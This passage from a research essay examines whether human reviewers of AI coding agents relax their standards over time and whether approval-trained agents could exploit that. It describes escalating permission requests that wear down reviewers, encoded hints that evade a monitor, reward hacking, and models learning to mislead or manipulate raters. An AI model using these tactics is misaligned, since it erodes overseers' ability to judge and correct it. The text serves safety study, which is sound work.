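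Even if the figures are exact, an approval rate can't reveal a reviewer's standard. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, and let H and F again be the hit and false-alarm rates, which here count refusals. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × H − (1 − b) × F.

This is one equation with three unknowns. If 7% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer (H = 1, F = 0) approves 93% of requests, or 186 out of 200. The reviewers below also approve 186 out of 200.

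| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 14 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Misses half of the bad requests | 28 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Refuses too much | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

Tracking the approval rate over time doesn't show whether a reviewer's standards have drifted. Suppose that 7 of the first 100 requests are bad and the reviewer refuses all of them, and that 14 of the next 100 are bad and the reviewer refuses only 7. The approval rate is 93% both times, although half of the bad requests now get through. The rise from 93% to 97% could also have happened without any drift. If Claude Code improved so that 3% of its requests were bad instead of 7%, the approval rate of a reviewer who made no mistakes would have risen by the same amount. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the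 same users, or how the rate changes during a session.

Users also influence which prompts they see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad, since 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. Users who silence routine prompts should see a riskier mix and, if their standard hasn't changed, approve a smaller share of it. But they also see fewer prompts, so the 97% may mostly come from users who kept the routine ones.

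The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they don't accept everything it shows them. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often be wrong. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because no work has been done yet. A plan also helps by putting several steps on one screen. If the agent could predict from the start that it would request 666, the plan could show the whole change at once.

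### What experienced users do

If repeated approval wears down people's standards, experienced users should supervise less than new ones. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, by McCain and colleagues, found one trend that fits this and another that seems not to. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. However, experienced users also interrupt it more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, gives the rate as 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions behind them and around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is one round of work by the agent in answer to a user's message.)

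Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise. New users are more likely to approve each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that they supervise as much as before. Users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse an action and can only interrupt the agent. If a turn brought five prompts and the user refused 3% of them, about 14 turns in 100 would contain a refusal. Four extra interruptions per 100 turns wouldn't make up for losing those refusals. The Decoder is also less positive about the trend, and remarks that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

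The comparison is also between different people. Those with hundreds of sessions kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the first day. The Decoder mentions other possible reasons for the rise in automatic approval, including more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to Claude Code. To show drift, researchers would have to follow the same users and give them the same kind of risky request at different times.

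Records from outside the company show less change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over the study's eight months. They objected more often after the agent had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts.

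This is consistent with an approval rate of 97%, because the two figures count different things. The dataset has about nine tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command, per user message, so a developer can let all nine through and then complain about the result. Waiting to see the result is a sensible way to catch a broken feature, which the developer will see, but a poor way to catch a file that everybody can now change, because the program will still work.

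In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. An automated scan found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the agent-written work and 0.15 in the shared work, which is evidence against the first explanation. But the sessions may have differed in other ways, and developers who hand over a whole project may have had lower standards from the start.

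### When agents write faster than people can review

Reviewing finished code is a slower version of the same job. A developer bundles changes into a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before the changes are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. After ten months they had nearly done so, and the company labelled around 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

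The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review came to cover more than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved without commenting. But the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat.

These results fit justified trust, which predicts fewer checks without more harm. They fit overload equally well, because a reviewer with twice as much to read has less time to write comments, whatever their standard. The flat revert rate is only moderately reassuring, because developers revert a change when somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The steepest rise in AI-written code also came after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so faults that emerge slowly had little time to appear. Automated reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, in which case the company had shifted that checking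 to software.

Other records of code review give mixed evidence on how much attention agents' work receives. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors, rather than reviewers in general, accounted for it.

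The same paper follows a heavily automated group that it calls fleet operators. Their review rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so roughly half of the apparent decline came from changes in which projects the data included rather than from changes in reviewers' habits.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Newcomers' pull requests of this kind went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' did, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged agents' work faster. Comments are an uncertain sign of human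 attention because automated reviewers write them too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of the comments.

None of these studies shows whether a reviewer would now accept a change they would once have refused. Most measure how much people look, and a person can look less without changing their mind about what is acceptable.

### Are organisations normalizing deviance with AI?

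The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that organisations are normalising deviance with AI, and Eric Brandwine of Amazon made the same case in 2026. The argument has some force, because the conditions Vaughan described at NASA before the Challenger disaster are easy to recognise in a software company, which has deadlines, ambiguous warnings and long periods when nothing goes wrong. But this similarity isn't evidence that the same process is under way.

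Some figures seem to support the claim. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts switched off, and that the share of users with a rule letting shell commands run unprompted was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost everything rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

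However, a rule stays in a settings file until someone deletes it, so the share of users who have one will tend to rise even if people become no more willing to write new ones. Deviance also requires a standard to deviate from, and a developer who switches off the prompts on a hobby project may never have promised to read them. Agents have also improved, so some of the extra freedom users give them may be reasonable.

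An organisation can also relax its rules openly. If it announces and defends the decision, that is not drift, even if others find its reasons weak. For example, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, it published its reasons and a test of the change.

To test for normalization of deviance, researchers would need a rule that an organisation wrote for itself, such as one barring agents from touching a production database without a second person's approval, and a record of every exception, with its date and the reason given. Independent raters could score how risky each exception was without knowing when it happened. The evidence would support normalization if exceptions grew riskier over time while the people granting them kept describing the risk as ordinary. It would be stronger if those people cited earlier exceptions as precedent, as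 NASA did in its briefing chart. As with the shuttle, researchers would also need data from organisations that had no accident, and a record of who made each decision.

### Tests with a planted error

Experimenters can remove much of the guesswork by planting a known bad step in the series, because everyone then faces the same request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving the command did no damage.

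The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The late figure is what one would expect from fatigue or habituation, and it is the most direct evidence so far that approval gets worse during a session. But the length of the session accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. The expectation that bad requests are rare could explain much of the remaining failure. So could the setting, since a tester working on someone else's pretend project has little to lose.

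The comparison between early and late prompts is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. Only testers who had gone through 50 prompts could see it that late, and they may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The company also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the fall could reflect either a laxer standard or a reduced ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

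The experiment's main limitation as evidence about drift is that nobody was led to the command in small steps. The command came as a sudden jump, so a shifted reference point can't explain why people approved it, and the experiment can't show whether a gradual approach would have made the outcome worse.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

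*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller laboratory study, recorded what people did before they accepted an agent's work. It gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it contained a mistake but passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

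Participants corrected 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which there was a usable result. They did some checking of their own in 65 cases, so neglect doesn't explain most of the misses. But in only 35 cases did they produce evidence that could expose the mistake, and in 5 of those they misread it. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the mistake.

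This looks more like a lack of sensitivity to mistakes than a lax standard. More advanced programmers found more of the mistakes, while frequent users of agents did no better or worse than others. If long experience with agents had eroded people's standards, frequent users should have done worse. However, a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 36.

Participants also corrected more of the hidden mistakes in the second round (51%) than in the first (28%), the opposite of what one would expect from fatigue. They had seen their results between rounds, and one participant said afterwards that seeing them had raised suspicions of a trap. Six tasks are also far fewer than 200 approvals.

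Seeing an obvious failure may have made participants more careful only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax. But the 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

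The participants judged finished programs in separate tasks, so none of them had to decide whether to let an agent go one step further than it had gone before.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would combine Anthropic's planted request with a gradual-versus-abrupt comparison. Participants would supervise an agent through 200 requests on a realistic project, with a written rule that the settings file must stay private. For a randomly chosen half, the agent would ask to set the file's permissions to 640, 644 and 664 before asking for 666. The other half would see three harmless permission requests at the same points before the same 666 request. The experiment would also randomly place that final request early, say at request 40, or late, at request 190. The gradual sequence would have the same number of steps and spacing in both positions.

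If a participant refused 644, the agent would have to leave the file at 640 and find another way to do its work, whereas the penny-jar estimates kept rising whatever people did. The strictest people would therefore drop out of the gradual group before reaching 666, and comparing only those who remain with the abrupt group would overstate the effect of gradual requests. Suppose that 390 people start the gradual sequence, 30% refuse somewhere along the way, and 80% of the remaining 273 approve 666. If half of the abrupt group approves it, the difference appears to be 30 percentage points. Counting everyone who started, the file reaches 666 in 56% of gradual cases, a difference of only 6 points. The full count measures whether an agent gets further by going slowly.

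The final request must also be hard to judge. Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time when it came without warning, and about 95% of the time late in a session. A climb could hardly raise approval rates that high any further, so the experiment would find no effect even if reference points do move. A pilot study should therefore look for a request that about half of fresh reviewers refuse. Each person should see only one such request, because someone who has spotted one trap will look for another. Adding a few harmless requests that look alarming would make it possible to measure the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's test lacks.

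With about 390 people per group, or 780 in total, the experiment comparing climb and jump would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, which is roughly the difference between approval rates of 50% and 60%. Half of each group would meet the final request early and half late. Anthropic's test had more than 780 participants. Testing whether a climb works better on people who are already tired would take about four times as many people, around 3,100, to detect an effect of the same size, because the experiment would have to measure a difference between two differences.

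## Whether agents trained on approval would learn to exploit drift

The proposed experiment fixes the agent's requests in advance and measures the reviewer. Real agents learn their habits in training, which relies partly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's ratings or comparisons of the program's outputs. Usually a second program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements and supplies the reward. If the raters' standards drift, the behaviour that training rewards can change too.

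This can happen in three ways, and each could produce an agent that makes requests its reviewers would once have refused.

The agent may simply inherit a drifted standard without having done anything to cause the drift. Suppose that raters refuse a borderline request 80% of the time at first, and that the rate falls steadily to 20% by the end of their work. A reward model that learns from all their labels will put the chance of refusal at about 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, and that the distortion carries over to the reward model and the agent.

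Training may also select for small departures because reviewers reject large ones. Suppose the reviewer with a tolerance of 5 has a sense of the gap that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent gains in proportion to how far an approved request departs from the rule. The reviewer nearly always approves a request at 2, which gains the agent 2. The reviewer approves a request at 4 about 84% of the time, for an average gain of 3.4, and a request at 6 about 16% of the time, for an average gain of about 1. Training that reinforces the requests with the highest average gain will therefore settle near 4, even if the agent doesn't plan or understand the reviewer. Once the reviewer's reference point has risen, the same process will settle on a larger departure.

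Or the agent may plan ahead, choosing its present actions to loosen later judgements. Suppose that only a departure of 10 is useful to the agent, bringing a gain of 10, and that it loses 0.2 in wasted effort on each smaller one. The reviewer with the moving reference would refuse a request at 10 if it came first, but would accept requests at 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and then 10. The agent loses 1 in total on the five smaller requests, which make the gain of 10 possible. An agent can learn this strategy only if its training gives early requests credit for later rewards.

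### Training without credit for later approvals

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives that credit by default. At each step i, it trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the current reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to keep only the current step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their agent maximises

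rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out a long project, but only one whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly through an unwanted strategy whose steps work only in combination. Using a causal diagram, they prove what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning what could raise its score if the agent controlled it directly. Under ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward. Under MONA, it includes only the current state and the two current rewards, because later events don't affect the agent's score. A reviewer's future leniency is part of a later state, so the agent has no incentive to increase it. The agent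 still has an incentive to win current approval, which it could do by misleading the reviewer about an action's consequences.

Researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automated grader rewarded tests for being correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its code scored highly on its own tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. With the same rewards, a model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

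In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by hinting at nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to do this through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor detected almost none of these hints. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without knowing nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its results.

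The last setting was a small grid world in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the released results for neural-network agents, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon over which a simpler version of the agent received credit, cheating became more likely.

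The experiments show that an agent given no credit for later rewards doesn't learn to set them up. But a program with a fixed standard gave the approval in all three settings, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a reviewer's standard can move. The case for applying MONA to drift therefore depends on the theorem.

The protection also depends on what the approval is based on. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish the task after each rewrite and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to that tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should judge whether a plan seems good, without looking at how it turned out. But people who use agents often rate a session after seeing the result. If training credits that rating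 to every action in the session, it rewards early actions for their effect on the final judgement.

Withholding outcomes also has a drawback, because raters may then reward answers merely for sounding pleasant. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues, whose 2025 proposal Farquhar and colleagues discuss, want to show raters a simulation of what an answer leads to. Knowing the outcome helps raters see through misleading answers, but it also means they can approve strategies that nobody understands because those strategies work. Farquhar and colleagues would rather withhold outcomes and find other ways to help raters judge single answers.

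Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid world with a program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what a developer could build. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned a task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

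### What one-step training leaves in place

An agent can move a reviewer's standard without any incentive to move it. Suppose an agent gains more from larger departures and optimises one request at a time. It asks the reviewer in the moving-reference model for the most that the reviewer will accept, which is always T beyond the reference point. Each approval then moves the reference by a × T, which is 1 when a = 0.2 and T = 5, so the requests rise from 5 at step 1 to 54 at step 50. The reviewer would have refused anything above 5 at the start, and the agent never gave up current reward for the sake of a later approval.

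An agent that planned ahead could do no better against this reviewer than a one-step agent, because the largest request the reviewer would accept also moves the reference furthest. MONA makes a difference only when an agent must give up immediate reward to loosen the standard, as with the five useless requests, which a one-step agent would never begin.

The table shows how far such an agent gets with different reviewers, all with a tolerance of 5.

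| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds to the original rule | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adapts slowly (a = 0.05) | 5 | 7.3 | 17.3 | None |
| Adapts faster (a = 0.2) | 5 | 14 | 54 | None |
| Adapts at 0.2, but gives the original rule a weight of one tenth | 5 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 50 |

When requests grew by a fixed 0.8 per step, the reviewer in the last row stopped them at a departure of 15.2. An agent that adjusts each request to what this reviewer will accept is never refused. Its requests grow more and more slowly towards 50, which is the tolerance divided by the weight on the original rule. This assumes that the agent knows the reviewer's limit exactly. A real agent would have to infer the limit from approvals and refusals, and would not get as far.

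All of this depends on the assumption that the agent gains from larger departures from the rule. If every approved request brings the same reward, the agent has no reason to depart from the rule, and an unpredictable reviewer makes departing riskier, since requests close to the reference point are the least likely to be rejected. Under MONA, the gain must also be immediate. Setting a file to 666 might let the current command succeed, or the overseer might rate the wider access as more useful. Access that only makes later work easier brings no reward unless the overseer gives credit for it in advance. The assumption is plausible for permissions, because a wider setting makes error messages go away, but seems much less plausible for most of what an agent does, such as reading files or correcting a document.

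Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA offers no guarantee. A one-step agent could set up a later hack by accident if the preparation also happened to earn immediate reward, but they consider it highly unlikely that such an agent would find and exploit one in the real world. When a reviewer's standards drift, no accident is needed, because each request leading to the large departure earns immediate reward. The reviewer approves one unwanted action after another, and each is a single-step hack, which MONA isn't meant to prevent.

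Their advice for single-step hacks is to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. This could backfire if the overseer's reference point moves. If the agent's work comes in 100 requests instead of 50, and the tolerance for each request stays the same, the last request reaches 104. The far-sighted part of MONA is more promising. An overseer who asks where 644 is leading, and not only how it differs from 640, could refuse early, but such an overseer would hardly be drifting in the first place.

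### Systems that change their judges

Before MONA, researchers had studied systems that improve their scores by changing the people whose behavior determines those scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the example of a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning to predict better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away users whose tastes are hard to guess. The paper examines when a learning algorithm would change its audience.

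One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 off the next one. An agent that learns only from current rewards should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward for future reward, which its designers did not intend. Simple one-step learners almost always defected. The researchers then trained groups of learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but cooperation often took over in large groups because the selection favoured learners that happened to cooperate.

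A company could add such a selection unintentionally. It might train every version of an agent one step at a time, then keep the version that collected the most approvals over a month of use. A version that gradually loosened its reviewers' standards would have an advantage.

Even without selection, a method that trains an agent only on immediate rewards can produce behavior that favors later ones. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even though it gave future rewards no weight. The algorithm estimates the value of each move from past results. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards produced by earlier cooperation, so the algorithm overestimated its value.

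Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news service, where selection between recommenders made users' interests change sooner and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders whose accuracy exceeded 60%, so a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

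The closest tested parallel to what one-step training leaves in place is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. A recommender that optimised long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting tastes. Myopic training thus removed part of the problem but left much of it. The percentages don't carry over to real people, because the simulated users followed rules taken from earlier theoretical work.

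*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theory. It lets a person's preferences depend on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change, whereas standard theory treats preferences as fixed. In the main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this at −100 now, but once he believed the theories, he would rate each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings he would give at each step, converting him produces a higher total over any horizon of more than two steps. The paper also proves, for a fairly broad class of cases, that influence is worthwhile for the system over a sufficiently long horizon if it can raise a person's average rating above the best the system could earn without it.

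Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click chooses it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not. Similarly, an alarming request could make a reviewer stricter for the rest of the day. An agent that plans ahead would then have a reason to avoid the request, but one that optimizes only for immediate approval would not account for the later refusals.

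Judging every action by the person's original preferences may well protect against drift when a reviewer has a sound written rule, but it can also lock in a bad starting point. If someone already believes in conspiracies when the system learns their preferences, it will keep them that way, even if they would otherwise have changed their mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable course.

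### From misled raters to a feedback loop

In 2024, two sets of experiments showed that language models could learn to take advantage of the people who rate them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether an imperfect reward was the cause. For comparison, they trained a model with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. The model became correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Its explanations on the questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Wen and colleagues concluded that models had learned from the imperfect reward to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

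The evaluators could misjudge an answer without changing their standards, because persuasive wrong answers make them less able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. MONA, which is designed to prevent reward hacking that spans multiple steps, wouldn't prevent this because the agent is rewarded for persuasion in the same step.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up in a chat window, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Reviewers may also differ in how fast they adapt. In the table above, one reviewer accepts a departure of 17 by step 50 and another accepts 54. An agent that could tell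 them apart could submit larger departures to the second, and checking only the average reviewer might not reveal this.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a later study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. In some, users' beliefs, values or actions moved away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. These studies make it more believable that ratings can reward harmful behaviour outside a simulation, but they don't show that a model learned the behaviour from those ratings.

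Mitchell and colleagues extend the concern to people who supervise agents, and describe a potential feedback loop. A reviewer who is tired or has lost track of the work approves plans quickly as long as the explanation reads well. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training can favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Such output gives the next reviewer less to question, so scrutiny falls further and the next round of approvals is worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, simply because developers measure approval when they want careful approval of correct actions.

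The argument is reasonable, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't measure the feedback loop it describes. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is some evidence for the first part of the loop, that reviewers' standards drift. The loop also requires approvals to enter training, and the paper doesn't show that any company trains its agents on clicks in permission prompts. Other signals could counteract the loop, since developers also measure whether agents complete their tasks, and a user who later discovers the damage may complain.

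The loop also mainly concerns attention. It should produce agents whose output is pleasant to skim, whereas gradual escalation has an advantage only with reviewers who still read the requests but judge them against the wrong standard.

### Why one person's drift may not reach the agent

Developers usually pool labels from many people, which reduces any one reviewer's influence. If 100 raters drift independently, each typically by 1 unit in either direction, their average moves by only about 0.1. The exam markers drifted in different directions, which suggests that pooling can help in practice. But averaging doesn't remove a change that all raters share, and raters who see the same agent take increasingly bold actions may well shift together.

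Errors in pooled labels can also be biased in one direction for other reasons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two sets of human feedback was systematic and biased in direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They didn't measure drift, but the result is a reason not to assume that raters' errors cancel out.

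A frozen reward model is a stronger obstacle, because once developers stop updating it, the agent's behaviour can no longer loosen the standard that trains it. Freezing preserves the standard the raters held when they labelled the data, which will be laxer if they had already drifted.

Developers also have reasons to keep collecting new labels as the agent changes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends doing this and showing raters the agent's current behaviour first, so that they know what it can do. In its experiment, a single video shifted people's preferences significantly. The paper distinguishes calibration from manipulation by whether the video fairly represents the agent's behaviour. That is a sensible test of honesty, but an honest video of an agent that has become bolder still presents bold behaviour as normal, so it could move the raters'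 reference point without misleading them.

Freezing the reward model may not help at all if it has already learned the drift. Suppose its training data consist of whole sessions, in which people accept 664 after 644 but refuse it after 600. The most accurate way to predict their answers is to compare each request with the previous one. A model that learns to do this will approve gradual increases, as those people did, however many times an agent tries them.

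AI graders don't get tired or feel awkward about contradicting themselves, and a grader that compares each request with a written rule has a fixed reference point. They can still inherit drift from human labels or give too much weight to precedent, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did. A more capable grader can also create new problems. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market to rate the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to reward the trick unknowingly. Mitchell and colleagues add that the shift from human to AI feedback weakens the idea that people can keep correcting these systems.

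### What would count as exploiting drift

No published experiment appears to have shown an agent learning to exploit drift in a reviewer's standards. Wen and colleagues studied evaluators whom a model could mislead, Williams and Carroll simulated users whom a model could manipulate, and the recommender experiments involved users whose tastes changed. None of these studies tracked changes in which actions a reviewer would accept and showed that an agent had learned to cause them.

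A series of growing requests wouldn't be enough to show that an agent plans to exploit drift, since an agent that optimises one step at a time can produce the same series. Requests that lower the agent's immediate reward and benefit it only through later leniency, like the five useless requests, would be evidence of planning. They should disappear when training stops crediting earlier requests for later approvals. They should also disappear when a new reviewer handles each request, because no reviewer would then carry a loosened standard forward. Changing reviewers in this way resembles Krueger and colleagues' method of moving learners between environments.

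If training has only selected for what reviewers accept, an agent's requests should keep growing even when later approvals earn it no credit, and stop growing when larger departures from the standard no longer benefit it. To test whether an agent has inherited a drifted standard, researchers could have the same raters judge the same items early and late in their work, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the agents trained with each model.

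Simulated reviewers would be enough to show that agents can learn these strategies through training, but not that the strategies work on people, because a simulated reviewer's reference point shifts only as programmed. If human reviewers don't adapt to small steps, an agent gains nothing by taking them.

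## Tests of measures against drift

Keeping a reviewer's standard fixed would prevent an agent from gaining by small steps, whatever the agent has learned in training. Much of the evidence on how to keep standards fixed comes from airport security and laboratory tasks. A measure that helps with one cause of lax approval often does nothing for another.

### Showing the total change

A reviewer whose reference point follows the last few steps needs to see the starting point again. The last prompt for the payment service's settings file would then show a change from 600 to 666 instead of from 664 to 666. Showing the starting point gives the original rule more weight in the moving-reference model. If that weight rose from one tenth to one half, the furthest departure an agent could reach would fall from 50 to 10.

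The closest tested case is joint evaluation, in which people see two options side by side instead of one at a time. In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered to pay more for a small portion overflowing a tiny cup than for a larger portion that didn't fill its much bigger container. People who saw both offered more for the larger portion.

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested the idea in hiring. They had 554 American students play employers, who learned a candidate's sex and first-round score on an arithmetic or word-search task. The employers could hire that candidate or a random one from the pool, and they earned $1 for every correct answer their hire gave in the second round. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but sex did not.

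In the arithmetic task, 65% of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw both, 3% chose the man and 57% the woman. Across both tasks, the share hiring the weaker candidate fell from 51% to 8%. Some of that fall would happen even if employers chose at random, because a second candidate gives them three options instead of two, but random choice would only lower the share from 50% to 33%.

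Bohnet and colleagues published this study in *Management Science* in 2015. Bazerman co-wrote both this paper and the penny-jar paper, but Gino, who was involved in collecting the penny-jar data, did not co-write this one. The study is a single laboratory experiment with students, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the journal's acceptance of the paper.

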